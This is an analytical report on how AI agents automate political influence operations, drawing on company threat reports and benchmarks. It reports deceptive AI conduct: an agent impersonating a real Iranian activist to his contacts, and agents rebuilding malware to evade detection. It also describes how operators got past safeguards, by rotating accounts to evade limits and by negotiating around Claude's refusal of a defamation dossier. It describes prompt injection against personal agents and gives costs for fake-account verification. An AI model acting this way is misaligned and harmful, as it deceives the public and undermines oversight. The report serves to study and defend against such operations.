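One operation impersonated a real person and used memory in more ways than any other. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). At least four of the operators worked for official NCRI media outlets.

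The operators used a shared agent platform named Viktor, which ran on Claude and kept separate long-term memory files for each workspace. Over time, they added banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One operator loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. These files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session.

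To impersonate the activist, the operators had the agent clone his personal Telegram account and read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his writing style. They told it in Persian that it was now the activist. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise the account was AI-assisted. More than 30 contacts also received the same invented news flash at the same time.

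The operators kept an archive of 51,944 messages from these conversations, analysed it, and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. This ran alongside a wider effort to profile Iranians from social media channels.

In this case the activist's posts supplied a real biography and style, and the archive supplied a history with particular people. The activist's contacts also presumably trusted him already, whereas an invented persona has to earn trust, which memory alone can't provide.

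The rest of the operation looked more like a conventional campaign. Software ran groups of Instagram accounts on coordinated schedules, and the accounts' first posts avoided naming the Mojahedin so that the posts would pass for neutral news. The operators created talking avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians and used them to promote the ten-point plan of Maryam Rajavi, the NCRI's president. They also spread a fabricated video attacking a member of the Pahlavi family, Iran's former royal house.

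People still supervised much of the work. A committee approved material, and a formal review process ran from correctors to managers. The operators shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, yet Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. The company thought central direction was likely but could not verify how much control there was.

Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale because the content appeared on several platforms through the NCRI's own media and amplifier accounts. It could not confirm how much authentic engagement those accounts drew. The scale also does not measure the private conversations well. Anthropic did not report how long those conversations lasted or whether any contact noticed a contradiction, so it is unclear how convincing the imitation remained.

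### When the notes are wrong

A mistake in the notes can come back whenever the program loads them. The characters in the *Generative Agents* village rarely invented whole events but did embellish. One correctly recalled that a neighbour was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Another said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. If a program saves such a detail, later replies can build on it.

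Even at a low error rate, mistakes add up over a campaign. Suppose 1% of saved posts contain a mistake and the mistakes are independent. After 84 posts, a persona has a 57% chance of carrying at least one, and the fifty personas together will have about 42 mistakes. A person could correct the notes, but that would bring back some of the work the system was supposed to save.

Conversation can also change a persona. The village's café worker, Isabella, rarely turned down other characters' suggestions for her party, even when they didn't suit her. She eventually said she was keen on literature, an interest she had picked up from them. Park and colleagues suspected that the model's training had made the characters too cooperative. The nurse, sent to argue with residents about the mayor, might likewise gradually adopt their view.

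Other notes are correct when the program saves them but later go out of date. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 234 scenarios in which facts, rules or decisions changed over many sessions. With one recent model, the strongest existing method gave the up-to-date answer only 20.5% of the time. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt did worse, at 14.9%. The researchers' own method, which marks replaced facts and flags anything that depended on them, reached 36.3%. They designed the scenarios to cause errors, so ordinary use should produce fewer. But pasting in every old post does not solve the problem. If the pool reopens, the nurse may still complain that it is closed, even if her prompt contains both the closure and the reopening.

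Starting a new session doesn't always clear drift either. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied long coding sessions and tested 23 models for departures from their usual assistant character. Some drifted substantially, the drift persisted across sessions, and condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably reset it. An invented persona may behave differently, but an operator who carries a summary into a new session could carry the drift with it.

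Finally, investigators can look for reused text. The MEK-linked operation replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the movement's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". In Kenya, a single operator had Claude produce political posts in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template, word for word, to market retail brands. Anthropic built detections around that pattern. The master file in the UAE-linked operation named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work.

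Anthropic could read the instructions, but social media companies see only the posts. Those that draw on a shared file may repeat a recognisable slogan or cite the same sources, or they may show no sign of the file.

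## How tools turn written posts into published ones

An AI persona with good notes can produce a convincing comment about the swimming pool, but someone or something still has to post it on a website. In a text-only campaign, a person copies and pastes it. Tools let software do this instead, though some tools add much more than others and some often fail.

### Six classes of tool

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by sending an email. Stein also separated narrow tools, which work with a single service, from general ones such as a web browser, which can operate almost any site. Six classes of tool are most useful to an influence operation.

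| Class of tool | What it changes | What the operation still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the web | Posts can refer to this morning's news | A way to publish |
| Producing images, audio and video | Personas get faces, and stories become videos | Somewhere to show them |
| Publishing through an official interface | A program can post without opening a web page | An account with permission to post |
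| Operating a browser | An agent can click and type on sites that offer no suitable interface | A logged-in account and a way to notice mistakes |
| Scheduling | Posts go out while the operator is asleep | Content that will still make sense later |
| Writing code | The operator can get new tools without hiring a programmer | Someone to decide what to build |

These tools are easy to find because ordinary office software needs them too. Stein estimates that action tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because more people gave agents general control of a computer or browser. The estimate is based on downloads, 90% of which were for software development, so it can't show how many propagandists use such tools.

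Agents that read the web still make many mistakes. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 77 everyday jobs that involved research on live websites, and the best agents completed 54.55% to the required standard. Even the strong agents lost more points on research than on any other part of the work. They often claimed more than the cited page supported, which matters less to someone who is inventing the news.

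The same study gives a rough idea of how quickly web-based work goes out of date. When the researchers rescored the finished work 30 days later, the average fell from 69% to 61% because the cited pages had changed. An operator who schedules posts about real events a month ahead faces a similar problem.

### Between the model's answer and a live post

Suppose the retired nurse in the mayoral campaign is due to post a complaint about the pool. The model returns the post in a format that lets a program separate it from any other text. The program adds a picture or link, chooses the nurse's account and schedules the post. At the scheduled time, it sends the post to the platform's API with the account's access token. If an agent is using a browser instead, it opens the page, types the text and presses the button. The platform then accepts the post, rejects it or asks for further verification.

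Before publication, the operator can approve the topic, read the draft, check the queue or confirm the final click. Afterward, the operator can only delete the post, which people may already have seen. Bad Grammar, the Russian operation that published its model's refusals as comments, evidently had no effective check on its drafts.

Some operators leave publishing to people. According to Anthropic, the Kenyan operator who had Claude write posts in batches of 50 sometimes received them in a small panel with a button to copy them all. The button saved typing, but somebody still had to put the posts online. At a Russian state-owned broadcaster, an employee used Claude to write on-screen captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air. The broadcaster already had editors, presenters and viewers, so Claude's text could reach an audience without any publishing tools.

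OpenAI described a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that combined software and people in another way. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted men who had clicked on an advertisement. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where human operators worked alongside automated software. The scammers kept people for the conversations that brought in the most money, in which a "mentor" pressed the victims to pay, using ChatGPT to write and translate the messages.

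AI companies can also add a pause. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, describes safety checks that may stop a task in ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex and ask the user to review the next action. In the API, the task stops without asking for review. These checks mainly guard against cyber misuse and agents that exceed their instructions. A request for confirmation would do little to stop a propagandist, who can just approve the post.

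### Building the system or working inside it

A model can help automate a campaign in two ways. It can write the software that runs the campaign, and that software may then work without the model. It can also work inside the system every day, writing the posts or choosing what to do next. Some operations do both.

| Case | What the model helped build | What the model did while the campaign ran |
|---|---|---|
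| Bangladeshi video operation | No building reported | Wrote stories whenever a program asked for a batch |
| LKM Company's news sites | No building reported | Wrote and rewrote articles in a fixed format |
| Malaysian election platform | Account dashboards and a voter-targeting system | Rewrote news and helped run the account network |
| MEK-linked operation | No building reported | Held conversations and produced content without a person directing each session |
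| China-linked "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts | Operators asked for code to automate logins and interactions | Wrote comments, edited images and tidied data |

A model can work inside a system every day with little autonomy. In the Bangladeshi and LKM cases, a program called the model at a fixed point and passed on the text it produced. The commercial network in Israel that Meta caught posting comments automatically also had a model connected to its software. The MEK-linked agent had more freedom because it replied to people whose messages nobody could predict.

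When an AI company closes an operator's account, an agent that chooses each action stops working until the operator connects another model, but a finished dashboard or posting script keeps running, although it may run out of new text. The company also has fewer chances to notice an operator who uses its model only to build these tools. A request for scheduling code may look like any other programmer's request, and the operator may need to make it only once. An operator who has the model write every post leaves a long record with the company.

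### A month of videos in Bangladesh

Anthropic traced one automated operation to a single person in Gaibandha District in Bangladesh. The content promoted the Awami League, which has been out of power since the 2024 uprising, and falsely accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator wrote privately that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work.

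A custom program connected to Claude and requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts each time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 batches. Claude could not generate images, so the operator probably used the prompts with another model.

The material then passed through a set of cloud-storage folders and was converted to audio and video. A second script uploaded the videos through YouTube's API, on a schedule set at least a month ahead. The operator also planned to feed livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The intended viewers were rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy, so besides increasing the output, video made the stories accessible to people who would have struggled to read them.

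Once set up, the system needed little supervision, though the operator still rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Anthropic attributes the upload script to the operator and does not report that Claude wrote it. Claude's confirmed contribution was therefore supplying the text, which fairly simple software then published.

Anthropic placed the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale because matching videos appeared on several Bangladesh-focused channels and profiles across the three platforms. It could not identify every channel that carried the output, and it found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. The rating shows that the videos spread across platforms, but it is weak evidence of how many people watched them.

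Anthropic discovered the operation through its own investigations. Its list of warning signs for other companies included the automation scripts and the format of the output. Asking for identical batches made the operator's work easier, but it also gave Anthropic a pattern to look for. Anthropic banned the accounts, which would have cut off new stories from Claude. Videos already in YouTube's queue could still have been published unless YouTube stopped them.

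### Seventy news sites and one agency

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, was behind the fabricated news sites. It registered their domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, and the articles carried the bylines of invented journalists. About 70 accounts on X matched the sites, and more than 250 other inauthentic accounts commented and spread the links.

Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work, adding a political slant for each audience. The prompts always specified the same structure, with exact length limits and three or four links to other pages, so software could publish the articles without anyone laying them out by hand. The links were partly meant to raise the sites in search results, which might have brought in readers who had never seen the X accounts.

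The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of roughly 127 per site. The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. At least 318 articles were about Congo, usually supporting its government on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic suspected that one or more paying customers had a stake in that conflict, but could not identify them.

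Anthropic did not report how many people worked on the network. It found one Claude account, but an agency's employees can share an account or do other parts of the job without AI, so the team could have been larger. The case shows how much a company can publish with a standard process, but not how many staff hours each article took.

Most of the articles drew little observable engagement, and Anthropic found no sign that they had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. It rated the operation Category Two, one category below the Bangladeshi operation, which had produced about a thirtieth as many stories. Anthropic says it disrupted the LKM network before the network could build an audience, so the low rating does not prove that the sites would have failed without the disruption.

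Automated publishing also helped expose the network. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Claude had adjusted the tone for different regions, but the timing and the underlying story still matched. The sites also shared hosting, with a single installation of the software serving them all. That let investigators connect about 70 apparently independent newsrooms to one operator account.

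A network of this kind does not need a hosted model. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a Russian network of fabricated news sites that generates text with open-weight models on its own machines. The company judged the network's impact significant compared with other Russian influence networks.

### Asking for login code

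OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who wanted help with writing and automation. They probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. OpenAI named their campaign "Data Center Bandwagon" because it blamed data centers for raising American families' electricity bills. Likely inauthentic accounts on X posted the campaign's comments and images, often beside links to real news reports.

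The users asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. OpenAI does not report whether they used any such code, so the requests show only what the team wanted. The users also gave ChatGPT clerical tasks, such as extracting usernames, adding or removing links and formatting data for worksheets. The worksheets suggest that people were still moving at least some of the material between programs.

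OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful breakout for the data center campaign, which had tried to join an argument many Americans were already having about electricity prices. Automation could add more comments to that argument without making anyone reply to them. OpenAI gave a Category One rating to a second group of accounts, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy.

### What simple scripts could already do

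Automated posting is much older than language models. In 2017, the Polish campaign that Nimmo placed in Category One sent 15,000 tweets in minutes, and commercial scheduling software has long let companies queue posts weeks ahead. The upload script in Bangladesh would have worked just as well with stories written by people. On this view, language models have replaced the writers but changed little about how posts are published.

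That fairly describes the Bangladeshi and LKM operations, but a model can also improve the publishing software itself, which a fixed script can't do.

The most familiar improvement is varied text, which removes the identical wording that has often exposed networks. But investigators could still recognise the same story in differently worded LKM articles when the copies appeared at almost the same time.

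An agent can also use web pages that nobody prepared it for. A traditional script that presses the third button on a page fails if the site moves that button, whereas an agent can read the labels and look for the right one. An operator can therefore use a site that has no official interface for software, or move to a new site without rewriting the whole program.

The third improvement is that a model can repair a script that stops working by reading the error message, changing the code and trying again. Bad Grammar's operators used a model to fix their Telegram posting code in 2024. Anthropic found a much more automated version in a Russian espionage operation, where AI agents rebuilt malicious software whenever security products detected it. The espionage operation shows that operators can automate repair as well as the original work, although it was a hacking campaign and Anthropic did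 not report the same kind of repair loop in its influence cases.

AI help with coding is now common. Stein found signs of it in 6% of new MCP servers (small programs that make tools available to agents) from January 2025 and 62% of those from February 2026. An operator with modest programming skills can therefore attempt a system that would once have required a developer, though they still have to recognise when it is doing the wrong thing.

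None of these abilities gives an operation trusted accounts or readers. OpenAI thought targeted advertisements were a key source of engagement for the romance scam. The scammers used AI to write the advertisements but had to pay a platform to show them to the right people.

### How reliably agents operate websites

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the best current test for this purpose. It gave agents 300 tasks on 20 purpose-built, working websites, including imitations of X, Slack and Gmail, with a limit of 50 browser actions per task. An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement. OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place, each passing 62.3% of tasks. An agent using the open-weight model Kimi 3.1 Pro passed 60.7%, so an operator would lose little reliability by avoiding the American companies.

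Agents did better on the sites most like social media. Codex completed 81.8% of the 44 communication tasks, which covered messaging, email and social posting. Tasks that spanned more than one site were harder, with a best score of 55.2%. An example would be reading a local newspaper and then posting about it on a social network.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) found a wider gap on an older set of test sites, where its strongest model completed 76.3% of single-site tasks but 35.4% of multi-site tasks. The model also completed 73.3% of the tasks that changed something on a site, which are the closest match to publishing a post.

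These figures could be too low or too high for an influence operation. Kerboua and colleagues discarded tasks that an agent had solved at the first attempt during screening, so simple jobs such as posting one sentence may be underrepresented. But the test software logged the agents in, and nobody had a reason to keep them off the imitation sites.

Agents have more trouble on live websites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 tasks across 144 real sites, blocking the final submission so that nobody received a false order or application. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of all tasks and 38.9% of the social ones. Agents ran into bot checks, repeated the same failed actions, or filled in a form without submitting it. The same model scored much higher on established tests, many of them on controlled sites, which suggests that the live setting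 caused part of the difficulty. Newer models would probably do better, but *ClawBench* left out tasks with mandatory phone or identity checks, so its scores don't reflect those obstacles.

Agents are far more reliable when they can call ready-made functions instead of navigating a web page. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best completion rate on simulated office tasks done through such functions rose from 43% in 2024 to 98% in 2026. Harmful mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%. These tasks differ from those in the browser tests, so the gap between the two sets of results doesn't measure the effect of the interface alone. Still, it helps explain why an operator with access to an official API would usually prefer it to a browser.

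A script that sends finished text through an API also avoids most of the cost of having an agent post through a website, because it does not need a model to inspect the page at every step. The Codex run in *WebArena-Pro* cost $166 for 300 tasks, or about 55 cents each, which is more than the 44 cents that Musser estimated for a human-written post. The comparison is rough because many of the tasks took longer than publishing a post.

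At a success rate of 81.8%, about 18 of the mayoral campaign's hundred daily posts would fail. The agent could try again only if it noticed the failure. If it missed the confirmation for a post that had gone out, a second attempt would publish the nurse's complaint twice.

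## What access to social media accounts adds

Kerboua and colleagues gave their agents accounts that were already logged in. The operator of a campaign has to get accounts, mainly by registering new fake ones, buying or renting existing ones, stealing them, or getting real people to let an agent act through theirs. These methods differ in how much the account costs, how readily people believe it, how long it lasts and who can cut off access.

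### Four kinds of access

| Kind of account | Cost | Credibility | Lifespan | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly created | Usually cents for a phone verification, plus upkeep | Low, with no history and no friends | From days to many months | The platform |
| Bought or rented | Higher if the seller charges for age or followers | Better at a glance, if the old posts suit the new persona | Until the platform notices the change or the rental ends | The platform, and sometimes the seller |
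| Stolen | The effort of the theft, or a thief's price | High among people who know the owner | Often short, because the owner may notice | The owner and the platform |
| Delegated by a real person | Nothing for a volunteer, a fee for anyone else | High, because the person exists | As long as the owner agrees | The owner, the platform and any company that runs the agent |

New accounts are the easiest to get in bulk, but those registered in bulk tend to have similar creation dates. Anthropic found that most of the 250 or more accounts commenting for the French advertising agency were created in June and July 2025, when the agency was also setting up its fabricated news sites.

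Buying older accounts avoids that problem. Meta removed a network run from France and Spain, probably by freelancers working for Russian individuals. The network used fake profiles to manage its Pages (public profiles for organisations and brands), and some of those profiles appeared to come from account farms, businesses that create and tend accounts for sale. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) acknowledges that an account with years of believable posts can pass checks on age and posting rate. For future work, it suggests looking instead for a sudden change, such as six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages.

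A stolen account comes with people who already trust its owner, but they are also the most likely to notice something odd. Operators sometimes use stolen accounts for purposes other than talking to these people. Another Russian network that Meta removed used compromised accounts, along with fake ones, to run Pages posing as local organisations. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated took over WhatsApp accounts and copied the conversations, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials this way. Anthropic does not report that the group sent political messages from the accounts, although the access might have allowed it.

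### Why a model cannot write an account's history

A model can write a life story for a fake retired nurse in seconds, but it can't change the date her account was created. The operator has to wait or buy an older account. Waiting takes little work, and a thousand accounts age as quickly as one. Meta thinks the 575,000 dormant accounts from Pakistan were ageing this way. The need for older accounts therefore delays a campaign more than it limits its size, and an operator who plans ahead can avoid most of the delay.

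Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network created some of its Pages months in advance and filled them with legitimate news. The operators then renamed these Pages all at once, just before the campaign began. About 15,200 accounts followed them. An AI agent could easily have supplied the harmless posts, but the operators would still have had to create the Pages months ahead.

Real followers are harder to produce because other people have to choose to follow. An operator can make its own accounts follow one another, but this adds no readers and links the accounts together. The Russian operation with the sham research institute had some of the most complete personas that Meta described. They had AI-generated faces, biographies and research articles, and the same invented analysts spoke to the camera in videos. The operation spent about $6,400 on advertising. When Meta removed it, about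 200 accounts followed its Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

The France and Spain network first ran patriotic advertisements without political content to attract real people, then put political posts in their feeds. It spent about $21,400 on advertising and had roughly 184,200 accounts following its Pages, or about 12 cents per follower, compared with $32 for the sham institute. The comparison is crude because some followers may have arrived without seeing an advertisement and the two networks wanted different audiences. Still, the institute's better-developed personas did not bring it followers.

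Joining a group also depends on other people. In the mayoral campaign, the administrator of a residents' group might ask the nurse which street she lives on. The model can name a street, but a member who lives there may wonder why they have never met her. Invented people do sometimes get in, as when an Iranian network targeting Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries posted in local activist groups on Facebook as researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates. Even then, the other members get to know a persona only as fast as they reply to it.

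### What it costs to verify a fake account

Most platforms try to confirm that a new user is a real person by texting a code to their phone number. Businesses with thousands of SIM cards sell the use of their numbers to people who want to get past this check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to track what these businesses charge.

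The researchers found 17 sellers of verifications and ranked them by web traffic. According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, they then looked among the ten largest for sellers that published both prices and stock and offered verifications of comparable quality. A script collects these sellers' prices and stock every day for each combination of more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The index averages the prices, weighted by stock, so a price with 10,000 verifications available counts ten times as much as one with 1,000.

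Over the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers face stricter rules. It cost 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The worldwide average was 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Roozenbeek told The Jerusalem Post that verification might cost more on messaging apps because they vet users more strictly.

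These prices are for a code, which doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At 26 cents a try, a verified account costs an average of $1.24 with the first seller and about 29 cents with the second. The platform may still remove the account later.

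The cost per account can also be lower than the listed price if several accounts share a phone number. *Identity Amortization* (2026) draws on an older study of Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts shared a number with at least four others. If the operator controls the number and doesn't pay for each verification code, using it for five accounts cuts the cost of each to a fifth.

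The operator in the earlier example needs 10,000 accounts a month because the platform removes each one after three days. At the average American price, verifying them would cost $2,600. Even if only 21% of the verifications worked, the total would be about $12,400, or roughly four cents for each of the 300,000 posts, compared with Musser's figure of 44 cents for writing a post by hand. Phone verification is therefore a small expense for an operator with any budget. The larger loss is whatever followers and familiarity each account gained in its three days.

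The researchers also looked at prices on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They attribute the difference to the visible phone numbers tied to Telegram and WhatsApp accounts. A persona posing as a local voter on those apps needs a local number, so an election raises demand for that country's numbers. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered.

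That explanation fits the pattern, but the index records prices and stock, not who is buying. Dek also noted that state operators often rely on their own closed infrastructure, which never appears in a public price list. The increase is a tiny deterrent, since 15% of WhatsApp's average price is about 15 cents.

### A thousand accounts aimed at Malaysia

The commercial platform that Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul shows how a business can organise cheap accounts. The operators, in a case Anthropic labels GTG-84005, used Claude to build and run a paid service for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. They disguised the service as a defence against disinformation, but in their own documents they advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

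The platform's software kept each of its roughly 1,000 fake X accounts active for a while so that the account would look real before the operators used it. A separate system used census data, electoral data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. It focused on race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in the country's politics.

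The operators also ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Claude rewrote real Malaysian news reports several times, and the site published them under invented bylines. The site also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets with the source removed. The operators produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude refused some of this work and identified one dossier as political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and continued.

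The dashboard let the user choose how many artificial views an account should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the sitting prime minister's account, intended to support him, but does not report that the account received them. The dashboard for a senior government official's account showed figures in the millions, but these came from the operators and Anthropic could not verify them. The number of accounts is Anthropic's own finding.

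Both figures represent small sums of money. According to the University of Cambridge, a 2022 study that Dek co-authored found that €10 bought about 90,000 fake views on a typical post. At that rate, a million would have cost around €110. A thousand phone verifications for X would have cost about $100 at the 2025 average price. The software that Claude had helped build, which managed the accounts and matched messages to constituencies, was probably worth far more to a client.

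Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. A million artificial views would not have moved it to a higher category, because they would not have come from real people.

Who paid for the work is still unknown. The request was for views in support of the prime minister, but that does not show that he or his government made it. The Istanbul company said it was not involved in the activity, did not know about it and had not approved it, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). It was checking whether someone, possibly a former associate, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge, and planned to file a criminal complaint.

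The operators had also sought a contract with the national regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission. Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. The regulator denied any involvement, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026), and began looking into the case. Malaysiakini's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026) reports that the deputy communications minister told parliament on 23 November 2026 that the investigation had made no further progress because the regulator was still waiting for a reply from Anthropic.

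Anthropic could close the Claude account and share what it had found. Removing the thousand accounts was up to X.

### A thousand accounts in support of a few

The commercial network in Israel used a similar number of weak accounts for the narrower job of making a few main accounts look popular. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It believes the network worked for several clients.

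The main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations, activists and civic groups. They criticised candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, posted partisan material in Togo and Gabon, and attacked the governments of Iran and Angola. Clusters of automated accounts then commented on the main accounts' posts, using AI to fit each comment to the post. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Platforms tend to promote posts that people are discussing, so the comments could bring a post to real users who did not follow the account. A small cluster also took part in the New York mayoral campaign by posting in local Facebook groups.

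Automated comments existed before language models, and in the 2022 study €10 bought about 200 of them. The model let the network write relevant comments on any post in any of its target countries. A comment that mentions what the post says looks more like a reader's reaction than a stock phrase does.

Meta counted about 248,000 accounts that followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts, and about 32,500 that followed at least one of its Pages. The 1,044 Instagram accounts that Meta removed could make up at most 0.4% of the Instagram followers, so almost all of those followers were outside the group Meta removed. Some of them may still have been fake, and Meta does not say how many were real people or how many followed because of the comments. The network spent only about $100 on advertising, so paid promotion on Meta's platforms explains little of its following.

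A much smaller Iranian network suggests that a thousand helper accounts are not essential. It had 31 Instagram accounts and about 79,400 followers. That is roughly 2,600 followers per account, compared with about 240 in the Israeli network, though the comparison favors the Iranian network because most of the Israeli accounts seem to have existed only to comment. The Iranian personas posed as American activists, students and graphic designers and ran political meme pages. They tagged real journalists and politicians and asked them to collaborate on posts, an approach that relied on reaching other people's audiences rather than imitating an audience.

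### When real people connect their own accounts

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can act through accounts that their users connect for ordinary reasons, such as getting help with email. If users also let the agent post on social media, its posts come from an account with a real history and friends who know the owner. In the mayoral campaign, the fifty invented residents would start with no connections, while fifty real residents with 150 local friends each would give the operator up to 7,500 on the first day, though many of those friends would be shared.

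The simplest way for a campaign to use real people's accounts would be to ask its supporters for access. Campaigns already ask supporters to share messages, and a supporter who reads and approves every post an AI agent drafts is doing the same thing with better software. But if the supporter agrees only once and the campaign then decides everything the agent posts, the supporter's neighbours would mistake the campaign's words for the supporter's own. A campaign that concealed this would be running an influence operation, though Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour might not cover it, because every identity involved would be real.

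An operator could also pay people for access. As a precedent without AI, Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues (2025), in *Covert political campaigning*, studied the hiring of social media influencers in the 2022 Philippine elections across Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok, and found high demand for influencers to campaign for candidates. Influencers sell both an audience and the work of addressing it, whereas someone with a personal agent could sell only permission and let the agent do the work. That might make it worthwhile to pay people with only a few hundred friends, who are too many for a campaign to brief individually. They would probably want far more than the ten cents it costs to verify a fake account, since they would be risking their own accounts and reputations.

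An attacker might not need the owner's agreement. They can hide instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an agent reading it will obey them, a method called prompt injection. Anthropic lists prompt injection against OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal agent, among the methods of opportunistic criminals who were looking for ways into networks and for data to sell or hold to ransom. Meta has built a filter to catch instructions hidden in emails and search results. Neither company describes anyone using prompt injection to spread political messages.

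In principle, one hidden instruction could reach many agents at once, so hijacking would take less effort per account than stealing passwords one at a time. But the owner or a friend could easily spot a public post in the owner's name, and an agent that asks before posting would alert the owner to the attempt. Private messages would be harder to notice, particularly if the owner already let the agent handle them.

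None of the influence operations in Anthropic's and Meta's 2026 reports appears to have worked through ordinary people's personal agents. Paying real account holders and hijacking agents have been documented separately, but the idea that a campaign will combine them with automated posting is still a prediction. It is plausible because the operator would get established accounts, with the age, friends and group memberships that are slow to build.

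More parties can revoke delegated access than any other kind, but they may have little reason to when a supporter is willing. The supporter has agreed to it, and the social media company sees a real resident posting about the swimming pool. A company that hosts the agents could notice the same campaign's instructions in thousands of users' sessions, unless the supporters run their agents on open-weight models at home.

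## What data about audiences adds

Once an operator has working accounts, data about audiences can help it decide which people to approach, what to say to them and whether to change course afterwards. In the mayoral campaign, an agent might search the residents' group for people who have complained about the council. It might find that one of them has young children and write to her about swimming lessons rather than the cost of running the pool. A week later, if posts about lessons had drawn more replies than posts about money, it could write more about lessons.

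| Use of data | What public posts can supply | What takes private data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to address | Who has complained about the council, and who defends it | Who is registered to vote, where the electoral roll is restricted |
| Tailoring what is said | Age, politics and interests, guessed from old posts | Things people keep to themselves, such as debts or illness |
| Learning from the response | Likes, replies and shares | Private messages, and answers to a survey |

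Operators can accomplish a lot without private data, but some use it. The platform aimed at Malaysia drew on voter records, and the MEK-linked operators built their profiles of Iranians partly from private conversations. Operators who buy ads can benefit from private data without handling it, because the advertising platform uses its own private data to choose who sees each ad.

### Choosing whom to address

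The reply accounts that Linvill and Warren found on X needed almost no data about their readers, but choosing whom to address can make a large difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position, and the researchers then compared people's agreement with that of a control group on a 100-point scale. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, but it moved those who had disagreed at the start by 15.2. Part of that gap may arise only because people who already agreed had less room to move, since somebody at 90 cannot rise by 15.

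A campaign that wants people to act should look for a different audience from one that wants to change their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which models urged people to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, a short conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who did not. An operator trying to fill a rally against the mayoral candidate therefore needs to find sympathisers, and one trying to change votes needs to find the candidate's supporters. Many residents will have made clear in public whether they support the candidate.

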